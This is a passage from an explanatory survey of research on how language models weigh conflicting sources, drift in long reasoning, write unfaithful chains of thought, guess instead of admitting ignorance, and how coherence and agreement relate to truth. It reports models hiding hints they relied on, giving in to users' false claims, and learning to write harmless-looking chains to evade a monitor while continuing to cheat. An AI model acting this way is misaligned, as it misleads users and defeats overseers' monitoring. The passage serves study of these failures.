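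Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured source preferences in 13 open-weight models. They used 7,440 pairs of equally plausible claims about fictional people, places and organizations, so that the models couldn't use stored knowledge to choose between them. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

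Repetition could reverse these preferences. The researchers set one table of facts from a government agency against a conflicting table from social media, and varied how the social media claim appeared:

| Social media side | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table printed twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users, named above a single table | 6.2 points |

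Two independent witnesses are better evidence than one, but repeating one witness's statement adds no evidence. The models responded strongly to repetition and only weakly to a second witness. Telling them to disregard repetition helped but usually didn't restore their original preferences. Extra training of one small model, Gemma 3 4B, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. The models had to choose an answer immediately, so the results may not apply to models that reason first.

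Order also matters. Schuster and colleagues presented every pair in both orders to cancel out the models' preference for a particular position, and models with a stronger position preference tended to show weaker source preferences.

Users may never learn that a model's sources disagreed. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) placed two conflicting statements in texts of about 1,000 words. Models almost always gave one answer without mentioning the other. The prompt asked for only a name, but models still failed to mention most conflicts when the researchers removed that instruction.

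### Four rules and one question

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how many countries have recognized same-sex marriage. Three search results give 37, 38 and 35. Suppose 38 is the current number and the other two are out of date.

Cattan and colleagues recommend **preferring the newest page** here, which gives 38 if the page with that figure is the latest. This rule fails if a new page copies the figure of 35 from an old article, because a page can be newer than its information. It would also be a poor rule for a question about how many countries had recognized same-sex marriage by 2022, since a newer page won't necessarily have better information about that.

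**Preferring the most reliable source** gives the wrong number if the 35 comes from a government site that nobody has updated and the 38 comes from a careful blogger. Reliability also depends on the subject. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The models in their paper, however, would generally rank a newspaper above an individual. Someone has to supply the ranking of sources, as with the priority orderings in belief revision.

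Reporting every conflicting answer can mislead readers when some answers are just outdated. Cattan and colleagues count a reply as a failure if it lists 35, 37 and 38 as competing views, but they accept one that gives the current figure and labels the others as older. Reporting each answer works better when the sources disagree about what to count. For example, one list might include Taiwan as a country and another might not, and the reader should know that.

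**Asking the user.** The user can say whether to include Taiwan, but probably doesn't know which total is current, since they asked to find out. The person who maintains a collection of documents may be a better person to ask. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that looks for contradictions when someone adds a document and asks a person to resolve them. Of the contradictions it reported, 95.1% were real, but it missed about a fifth of those present. Resolving the reported ones cut the share of affected questions with contaminated source material from 85% to 18%. However, the researchers simulated the person's decisions and couldn't establish that the answers became more accurate.

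Choosing among these rules requires knowing why the sources disagree. Cattan and colleagues had experts label the search results for 458 questions by type of conflict, and the best of five models identified the type 65.3% of the time. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer the questions and judge whether each of its own answers suited the type of conflict.

| Type of conflict | Standard prompt | Model first identifies the type | Model receives the correct type |
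|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
| Outdated or false information | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |

Knowing the type of conflict helped the model much more with conflicting opinions, where it only has to present the different views fairly. When some of the information is outdated or false, the model must also work out which source is right, and the label doesn't identify the correct one.

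## How fluent reasoning comes apart from the facts

A model can reach false conclusions even when its premises and sources agree. Its reasoning drifts from the truth when it stays fluent and coherent but its claims stop matching the facts. This can happen for several reasons, and fixing one may not fix another. For example, checking a model's arithmetic won't reveal that it made up the numbers.

### Small errors over many steps

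Suppose a chain of thought has T steps and the model gets each one wrong with probability e. The first step is right with probability 1 − e. If an error at one step doesn't affect the chance of an error at the next, the first two steps are both right with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e), and all T steps are right with probability

(1 − e)<sup>T</sup>

A model that is 99% accurate at each step (e = 0.01) would complete a hundred steps (T = 100) without a mistake only about 37% of the time, since 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37.

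*When Thinking Drifts* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to reasoning about videos and simplifies it to 1 − Te, which works only when Te is small. In the example above, Te is 1, so the simplified formula would give a zero chance of success.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to calculate how long a task a model can complete. If p is the accuracy per step, the chance of getting every step right falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. That chance falls to 50% after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. A model that looks only slightly better on short questions may therefore complete tasks ten times as long.

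The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for illustration, and in their experiment the error rate did not stay constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without a chain of thought, was almost perfect at the first turn, but its chance of a perfect run fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% to cause that drop, so the model must have become less accurate during the task.

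To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were right, and it fell further as the share of wrong ones rose. Mistakes in the context made new mistakes more likely, even in larger models, but not in models that reasoned before answering. GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and Claude Sonnet 4 carried out 432.

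The other assumption often fails too, because reasoning models recheck their work. If a model corrects nine in ten of its mistakes, the effective error rate in the first example drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of finishing without an error rises from 37% to 90%. A fixed 1% error rate would also leave only 28% of 128-step formal chains free of mistakes, yet most of the reasoning models described earlier answered at least 95% of such problems correctly. The formula is a fair warning about long, unchecked tasks, but it can't predict how a particular model will perform unless someone has measured how often that model makes and corrects mistakes on similar work.

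### Building on an early mistake

A single false claim near the start of a chain can make the conclusion false even if every later step is valid. Luo and colleagues call this "visual thinking drift" when it happens in reasoning about videos. One of their questions asks whether an electric device might not work because it was unplugged from the beginning or because the person unplugged it during the video. The video doesn't show anyone plugging it in, but a model wrote that the person "is seen plugging in the red electric device". It then concluded that the person might have unplugged it later, which would be reasonable if the first claim were true.

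Luo and colleagues attribute the drift to how a model chooses each word, which depends partly on the text so far and partly on the video. As the reasoning chain grows, the model attends more to its own text, so the video has less influence. Once the model has written an invented detail, it uses that detail as evidence in the rest of the chain.

They compared direct answers with answers after a chain of thought on ten sets of video questions. These are some of the accuracy scores:

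| Questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, direct → chain | GPT-4o, direct → chain |
|---|---|---|
| Video-MME, general understanding | 59.2% → 54.7% | 68.7% → 67.0% |
| VideoHallucer, resistance to invented details | 51.8% → 44.1% | 61.8% → 63.4% |
| EventHallusion, resistance to invented events | 64.5% → 67.3% | 83.9% → 83.6% |
| VSI-Bench, spatial reasoning | 32.3% → 31.4% | 27.8% → 45.3% |

The chain lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, on eight of the ten sets but raised GPT-4o's on at least seven. Chains helped most with tasks such as counting and did more harm on quick judgments, such as whether the scene had changed. The scores are compatible with the explanation about attention but don't test it directly, and the small model improved on one of the two tests of invented content.

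The researchers then trained the small model to refer to what the video shows. They gave it an extra reward when its answer was right and its reasoning chain cited the relevant visual evidence, as judged by another model. When both models wrote chains, the trained model beat the original by about 4 points on average. It beat the original's direct answers by only about 1.7 points, so more than half of the gain was accuracy that the original had lost by writing a chain.

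Earlier work found the same pattern in text. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then supported with a false claim. When the researchers asked about these claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognized 87%. The models could reject many of the claims, but they made them after they had already given an answer.

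Reasoning before answering removes that problem, but the user can also introduce a mistake. *MM-Snowball* (2026) describes conversations about an image in which one question assumes the image contains an object that isn't there, for example by asking why it is running. Later questions call the object "it" and ask the model to reason about causes. Models tended to keep their answers consistent with the conversation instead of the image.

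In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models that reason about images. They took the questions each model had answered correctly and asked them again, this time with the user suggesting a wrong answer. On average across five ways of expressing the wrong answer, Gemini 3 Flash switched to it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 40%, GPT-5.4 Mini 43% and Mistral Small 4 60%. Stating the wrong answer plainly usually had more effect than stating it confidently or appealing to authority.

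Writing out a correct answer before the user objected didn't always help the model. The rate fell from 37% to 11% for Grok 4.2 but rose from 40% to 51% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models can still build on a false claim, even though the reasoning models in the running-total experiment had no trouble with wrong totals in their context. One possible reason for the difference is that a model can easily recompute a sum, while a user's claim about an image may look like new information.

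Mistakes become harder to find as other agents build on them. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), false figures passed through four stages of a pipeline, from raw numbers to conclusions in an approved text, and GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 21 percentage points. Checking between stages made the share of false claims in the final text 42 percentage points lower than using the same tools only at the end. The first check alone caught 75% of the false claims, because they were still plain numbers that a program could compare with reference values. This method requires correct reference values.

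### Explanations written after the answer

A chain of thought can also justify an answer that the model reached in some other way. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this. In one case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came out as 0.8, giving a final answer of 4. An analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

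Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it correctly describes what led the model to its answer. Barez and colleagues require that the stated steps affect the answer and that the chain include every critical cause. A faithful chain can still be wrong, because the model may have followed a bad argument. A model can also reach a true answer and give an unfaithful chain for it.

For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 reasoning chains from four small or older models answering questions on logic, general facts, mathematics and biology.

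| | Faithful chain | Unfaithful chain |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The reasoning chain was unfaithful for 23% of the right answers and 52% of the wrong ones. An unfaithful chain is therefore a warning sign of a wrong answer, but the experts considered the chain faithful for almost half of the wrong answers. They judged that the model had written 42% of the unfaithful chains to justify an answer it had already chosen. Most of the others had gaps or irrelevant steps.

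The experts based these labels on the text alone because they couldn't observe what happened inside the models. They treated skipped steps as a sign of unfaithfulness, although a writer may skip a step just to be brief. They also couldn't detect a hidden shortcut if the written steps were in order.

Hints provide a more direct test because researchers can compare a model's answers with and without them. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In the remaining cases, their chains of thought presented the answer as the result of ordinary reasoning.

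*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought that omits a hint the model used may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. No short explanation can include every influence on an answer. A practical standard is whether a reader can predict the model's answer from the chain, and a chain can meet it without mentioning the hint.

How much the omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A reader can use the chain to follow the argument for 4, but can't tell from it that the model would have answered 5 if the hint had said 5. If the hint decided the answer, it is a critical cause, which Barez and colleagues' definition requires the chain to mention. They accept that a chain may leave out minor influences and that tests with hints can overstate the problem.

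They also distinguish between three kinds of unfaithful chain. A chain that conceals the influence of a hint is actively misleading. A chain with an error that the model silently corrects can be partly useful. For example, the model might calculate a triangle's longest side as 16 and then use the correct value, 13, in the next step. A chain that leaves out a shortcut is "lossy, not false" and can still be informative if someone verifies it.

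Their example of a shortcut is how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It combined something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and 60 with a separate calculation, but when asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Calling that description "lossy" seems generous, because the researchers found a different procedure. The description is still useful for checking the sum, since the method it describes works.

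On harder problems, a model may need its chain of thought to reach its answer. Islam and colleagues examined visual mathematics problems on which a model had given in to the user's wrong answer. When they replaced the model's chain with the one it had written before the user interfered, 79.2% of the answers became correct again. The chain clearly affected the answer, but the restored chain may have contained the correct answer, which the model could have copied.

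When a chain of thought improves accuracy, some of the benefit may come from the extra computation that a longer text allows, rather than from what the text says. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which models solved more problems after adding meaningless filler such as dots, and others in which models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as those trained on correct reasoning.

A chain of thought that leaves out much of the model's computation can still be useful for monitoring, for example if the model writes that it plans to cheat on a task. But when developers penalized models for chains that a monitor found suspicious, the models learned to write harmless-looking chains and kept cheating. The review also found that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, including 14 of 35 on medicine, relied on the chain as an account of how the model worked.

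### Rewards for guessing

A model can't use reasoning to recover an arbitrary fact it never learned. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Each answer is plausible and consistent with the question, so checking a single reply for consistency wouldn't reveal the mistake, though the three replies contradict one another.

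Kalai and colleagues trace such answers partly to the initial training on large amounts of text. They show that a model that produces only true statements must also be good at telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true and half are plausible errors, and the model classifies a statement as true if it gives it a high enough probability. Their result is

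err ≥ 2 × err<sub>iiv</sub> − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of errors in the text the model generates, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of statements it misclassifies in the test. |V| is the number of valid statements, and |E| is the number of possible errors. The last term, δ, measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training text, and the researchers argue it is small after this stage of training.

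Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small here too. If the model cannot tell the right date from the others, it will misclassify many statements, and the formula implies that it will also generate many errors, even if the training text contains no mistakes. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should invent at least 20% of birthdays at this stage.

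Despite this result, a model can avoid false answers by saying "I don't know", and later training could encourage this. Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage it, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, compared with 0 for "I don't know". Developers who train or select models for high benchmark scores will therefore favor guessing.

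A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs k points and the model is right with probability p, the expected score for answering is

p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). A model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% sure when the penalty is one point, or more than 90% sure when the penalty is nine points. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalizing uncertainty, because adding a few tests for false answers would do little if the most prominent scores still rewarded guessing.

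Their argument shows that the usual scoring creates an incentive to guess, but not how many of a model's false answers result from it. Longer reasoning doesn't reliably reduce false answers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes several studies up to June 2025 in which reasoning models made up facts more often than other models or were worse at declining unanswerable questions. Those models are now old, and the survey also describes methods that use step-by-step reasoning to catch false claims. Step-by-step reasoning can help a model detect gaps in its knowledge, but training that rewards only right answers gives it little incentive to admit them.

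### Persuading the checker

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, and a fluent reasoning chain can also mislead the judge. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) gave judge models an answer either alone or with the chain that led to it. They instructed the judges to output "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise.

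When asked who the girl is in Green Day's video for "21 Guns", Qwen3-8B answered Amanda Kessel instead of Lisa Stelly. Its reasoning chain contained the wrong album for the song and a claim that Kessel was a fan with a connection to the band, followed by "Let me make sure. Yes". These words made the chain look more careful but added no evidence, because the model hadn't looked anything up.

The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted on 500 short factual questions. Qwen3-8B had answered 23.2% of these questions correctly, and DeepSeek-V3.1 46.4%.

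| Judge | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, alone → with chain | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers, alone → with chain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 23% → 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 17% → 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 18% → 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 12% → 63% |

When the chains came from the small model, two of the three stronger judges used them to find errors, and GPT-4o's results hardly changed. Claude also became too strict, rejecting 44% of right answers, up from 9%. When the chains came from DeepSeek-V3.1, every judge accepted far more wrong answers than without them. Tu and colleagues suspect that these chains were more plausible and better organized. If so, better reasoning ability can also make a model's mistakes harder to catch.

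In another experiment, the researchers inserted irrelevant sentences into Qwen3-8B's reasoning chains and left the answers unchanged. Adding four true sentences at the beginning, including one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, cut GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 48.6% to 18.4%. Changing the stated orbit from 365 days to 100 lowered it only a little more, to 13.4%. Three versions with more false statements gave rates of 8.6%, 7.8% and 23.4%, so adding falsehoods had no consistent effect. Breaking the flow of the chain affected GPT-4o much more than adding false statements did.

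A sensible judge might also distrust a chain that begins with random facts about astronomy. The inserted sentences had nothing to do with the questions, so the experiment doesn't show how judges react to false statements that matter to the answer. The judges also had to give their verdicts immediately. Newer judges that can reason first or look up facts may be harder to persuade.

### When actions and explanations come apart

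A model's explanation is easier to test when the model acts on it and someone can measure the result. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested explanations this way on two tasks, mainly using Claude Opus 4.5. In each round, the model received measurements, proposed a cause for the current performance, chose a change and then received new measurements.

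One task was to make short programs run faster by changing how a compiler translated them into machine instructions. The model had only indirect information about what the processor was doing, such as how often it failed to find data in its fast memory, the cache. The other task was to improve the training of a small image-recognition network by adjusting hyperparameters, settings such as how quickly the network learns. For this task, the model had the network's errors and other direct measures of how training was going.

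Chacón Sartori used two measures. Action success is the share of changes that improved the result, whatever the explanation. Explanation success is the share of a model's explanations whose predicted effects appeared in the measurements. For example, when the predicted effect is fewer cache misses, the explanation counts as right if cache misses fall.

| Task | Actions that succeeded | Explanations that matched the measurements |
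|---|---|---|
| Compiler tuning | 72% | 41% |
| Hyperparameter tuning | 60% | 90% |

In one compiler example, the model recommended processing several values at once to reduce cache misses. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%, so something else must have caused the speedup. In a hyperparameter example, the model correctly recognized that a new training method had made learning unstable. It then limited the size of each update, but the network's error on held-out data rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

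Chacón Sartori suggests that the model relied on familiar rules of thumb for compilers, which often work even when the stated reason is wrong. The measurements in the hyperparameter task made the problem easier to diagnose, but a correct diagnosis doesn't show which of many possible changes will fix it.

The explanation scores are rough. A predicted change can appear by coincidence, and a correct explanation counts as wrong if it involves something the measurements don't capture. The second problem is probably worse for compilers, where much of the processor's activity is hidden, so the model may have been right more than 41% of the time. Chacón Sartori estimates that such errors could shift the explanation scores by 10 to 15 points, which is much less than the gap between 41% and 90%.

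The cause of the gap is less clear, because the study covers only two tasks and Chacón Sartori didn't vary how much the model could observe in either. The tasks also differed in other ways, such as the number of available changes (12 for compilers and 24 for hyperparameters). Hiding some of the measurements in the hyperparameter task would be a better test. The compiler result may also be unstable. In an additional experiment with different amounts of past feedback, average action success was only 20% to 33%, and the paper doesn't reconcile these figures with the 72%.

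Chacón Sartori required the model to give its observations, explanation and chosen action in a fixed format, and assumed that this made every explanation coherent instead of measuring coherence. But a model can fill in every field and still contradict itself. The results show that well-organized explanations can be wrong even when the actions work, but they don't show whether more coherent explanations were more accurate.

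## Why agreement and coherence do not establish truth

Chacón Sartori's experiments left open whether a more coherent explanation is more likely to be true. Philosophers have argued about this for decades. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. To fit together, beliefs must support each other as well as be consistent. "The parcel left on Monday" and "the courier collected it on Monday" support each other because each makes the other more likely. "The parcel left on Monday" and "the sender owns a horse" are consistent, but neither makes the other more likely.

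Several methods for catching language models' mistakes, or for training models without human help, treat agreement among a model's own answers as a sign of truth.

### Many coherent stories

Suppose a parcel arrives late. In one story it left on Monday, the van broke down, and the replacement driver missed the Friday delivery. In another it left on Tuesday, and a strike closed the depot until after the weekend. Each story is coherent and explains the delay, but they can't both be true, and nothing in either story shows which one is.

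The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes the alternative systems objection, which is that conflicting systems of belief can be equally coherent. The closely related isolation objection is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it can't show by itself that any of them match the world. Olsson's *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002) points out that a well-composed novel is usually not true, although it may be far more coherent than reality.

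Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. A memory of handing over the parcel then has some credibility before anyone compares it with the rest of the story. The remaining dispute is about how much credibility such a belief must have on its own.

### What witnesses can establish

In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis considered several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. One report alone may be weak evidence, but witnesses who were all wrong would be unlikely to tell the same story, because there are countless false ones. Lewis compared such a coincidence to drawing the only white marble from a huge collection several times in a row. The best explanation of the agreement is that the story is true.

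Lewis thought this worked only if each report had at least slight initial credibility. Laurence BonJour used the same example in 1985 to argue that the reports needed none, because if the witnesses were independent, enough agreement would leave truth as the only available explanation.

Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.1 before anyone reports it, and each witness is four times as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. The odds in its favor start at 1 to 9. One report multiplies them by four, giving 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/(4 + 9), or about 0.31. A second independent report multiplies them by four again, giving 16 to 9, which is a probability of 0.64.

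| Reports | Odds | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| One witness | 4 to 9 | 0.31 |
| Two independent witnesses | 16 to 9 | 0.64 |
| Three independent witnesses | 64 to 9 | 0.88 |
| Two copies of one witness's report | 4 to 9 | 0.31 |
| Any number of witnesses with no reliability | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |

A second witness who copies the first adds no evidence, because they would repeat the first report whether the claim was true or false. If the second witness might have copied, their report adds some evidence, but less than an independent report would. Suppose a witness reporting independently asserts the claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false, and there is an even chance that the second witness copied the first. If both assert the claim, its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

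The last row supports Lewis. If one report leaves the probability unchanged, the witness must be equally likely to make it whether the claim is true or false, so the report multiplies the odds by 1. Further reports of this kind do the same, so the probability never changes. Michael Huemer published an argument of this type in 1997, and Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002.

A witness can be wrong nearly all the time and still have some credibility, which makes BonJour's view tempting. Imagine a crime with 1,000 equally likely suspects, and witnesses who each name the culprit only 1% of the time and otherwise accuse an innocent person at random. Each witness is still ten times as likely to name the culprit as someone picking a suspect at random. If four of them independently name the same person, the probability that this person is guilty is about 91%. The probability is this high because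 mistaken witnesses rarely accuse the same person. If they tend to accuse the same innocent man, perhaps because he fits the stereotype of a criminal, their agreement is much weaker evidence of guilt.

Some philosophers still defend BonJour. Huemer later rejected his own proof and proposed other definitions of independence and of having no credibility. Under these definitions, agreement between reports that individually have no credibility can raise the probability of a claim. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Huemer showed only that this can happen, not that it must, and that his definitions are less widely used than the standard ones. BonJour himself gradually moved away from coherentism.

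### Is a more coherent story more likely to be true?

Lewis's argument is compatible with a more modest claim. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann treat coherence as a property that, all else being equal, raises confidence in reports from independent, partially reliable sources. This does not establish a general rule that the more coherent of two sets of such reports is always more likely to be true.

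Testing that rule requires a way to measure coherence. One measure divides the probability that both of two claims are true by the probability that at least one is. Any two witnesses who say the same thing get the maximum score of 1. Another measure, from Tomoji Shogenji, divides the probability that both claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities. With ten equally likely suspects, two witnesses who both name Steve score 0.1/(0.1 × 0.1), or 10. Two who both say it was Steve, Martin or David score 0.3/(0.3 × 0.3), or about 3.3. Shogenji's measure therefore gives a higher score when witnesses agree on a more specific claim.

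Adding an explanation can make a story more coherent but less probable. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together poorly until we add "Tweety is a penguin." But the three claims are less likely to be true together than the first two alone, because the third could be false even if the first two are true. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield used a similar example in 1994 to argue that coherence doesn't lead to truth.

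Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson replied that the comparison leaves out the evidence. If a third witness reports that Tweety is a penguin, that new information can make the larger set more probable than the smaller one was before the report. When a language model invents a detail to make its story fit together, it adds a claim without any new evidence for it.

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, show that the general rule fails even with independent and partly reliable sources. Suppose each of three sources makes one claim. The probability that all three are true, given the reports, is

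a<sub>0</sub> / (a<sub>0</sub> + a<sub>1</sub>x + a<sub>2</sub>x² + a<sub>3</sub>x³)

Here a<sub>0</sub> is the probability, before any reports, that none of the claims is false, a<sub>1</sub> is the probability that exactly one is, and so on. x is the probability that a source asserts a claim if the claim is false, divided by the probability that it asserts the claim if the claim is true. A smaller x means more reliable sources. In the earlier witness example, x was 1/4.

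The table compares two sets of claims.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None false | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One false | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Two false | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| All false | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Probability after reports from good sources (x = 0.1) | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Probability after reports from poorer sources (x = 0.5) | 0.17 | 0.15 |

When the sources are good, the main danger is that a single report is wrong, which is more likely in Set 1. When they are poorer, two wrong reports are also a serious possibility, and this counts more against Set 2. A measure of coherence depends only on the claims, so it ranks the two sets the same way however reliable the sources are. Whichever set it ranks higher is less likely to be true than the other at some level of reliability.

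The differences are small, though, and the result shows only that the rule cannot hold without exceptions. Olsson, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry on the subject, later proved a similar theorem that needs only two witnesses making the same claim. Critics of both theorems object that a fair comparison should hold more factors equal, but holding enough of them equal would make the rule true by definition. Bovens and Hartmann think the most doubtful assumption is that any two sets can be ranked by coherence.

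In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, higher coherence usually went with higher probability under almost all the established measures. So it is reasonable to treat coherence as a fallible sign of truth when the sources are independent and at least somewhat reliable. With language models, those conditions are often in doubt.

### Asking a model the same question again

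Answer voting means asking a model a question several times and keeping the most common answer. The answers can differ because the model chooses words partly at random. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A vote among five answers will be right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote will be right only 32% of the time. With more answers, these figures move towards 100% and 0%.

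Voting therefore finds the answer the model is most likely to give. This helps with occasional slips in arithmetic, since wrong sums tend to scatter over many numbers, like the random accusations in the crime example. It doesn't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia nine times in ten, sampling another hundred answers will give a better estimate of how often it makes that mistake, but no more evidence about which city is the capital.

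Semantic entropy uses the same kind of repetition to estimate how uncertain a model is. A program collects several answers and groups those with the same meaning, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one answer. A common test is whether each answer implies the other. If p<sub>c</sub> is the share of answers in group c, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p<sub>c</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>c</sub>

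Entropy is 0 when all ten answers have the same meaning and 1 when they split evenly between two meanings. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 invented for Adam Kalai give an entropy of about 1.6, which would be a useful warning that the model was guessing. An entropy of 0 shows only that the model kept giving the same answer.

### Mistakes that a model repeats every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that pass this kind of test. They took a model's top answer to a question and drew 15 more at random. They called a wrong top answer a self-consistent error if the other 15 all meant the same thing as it did, and an inconsistent error if the answers varied.

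They counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, using science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Repeating a question to check for a consistent answer will therefore miss a larger share of a bigger model's mistakes. The models all date from 2024, and the researchers used a fairly low randomness setting, so some of the self-consistent errors might have varied at a higher one.

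Tan and colleagues then tested several ways to detect wrong answers. The table shows their results, averaged over four models and both sets of questions. A score of 1 means the detector always rates a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, and random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.75 | 0.56 |
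| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Same probe, plus a second model's activity | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy went from one of the best detectors to slightly worse than guessing. That drop follows almost directly from its definition, because it measures how much the answers vary in meaning and the researchers selected errors on which the answers didn't vary. The other detectors' drops are more informative. Even a probe, a small program trained to recognize wrong answers from a model's internal activity, had more trouble with errors that the model repeated every time.

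The best results came from letting a second model read the answer and training another probe on its internal activity. The detector combines the two probes' scores as

(1 − λ) × first model's score + λ × second model's score

where the researchers choose λ by testing different values on separate examples. They tried this because different models seldom repeat the same mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently.

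A second model thus provides more independent evidence than a second answer from the first, but independence may not explain the whole improvement. Llama 3.1 70B is five times as large as Qwen2.5-14B and probably contains more knowledge. When the researchers used Qwen2.5-72B to check answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best λ was 1, meaning that the detector made no use of the smaller model's activity. Small second models still helped a little, raising the score on science questions from 0.825 to 0.836 or 0.845. The probes also need training examples already marked right or wrong, so this method uses outside information about the truth, unlike voting and semantic entropy.

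### Choosing labels that fit together

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't show whether its answer fits with its answers to other questions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that compares answers to many questions at once. ICM is meant to train models without human labels, because people may be unable to judge the work of models more capable than they are.

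In one task, each example contains a school math problem and a proposed solution, and the label is "true" or "false". ICM looks for a complete set of labels, D, with the highest score

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

To calculate P(D), the model estimates the probability of each label from all the other labeled examples, and the program adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The total is high if the labels follow a pattern that the model recognizes, such as "true" for correct mathematics and "false" for mistakes. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two solutions with different final answers both labeled "true". The constant α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D). Without I(D), labeling every solution "true" would score well, because each label would be easy to predict from the others.

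There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, or one it has already labeled, and gives it the label that the model considers most likely in light of the others.
3. It resolves any contradictions by changing labels to whichever consistent combination scores best.
4. It keeps the changes if the total score rises. If the score changes by Δ, a negative number, it keeps them with probability e<sup>Δ/T</sup>.

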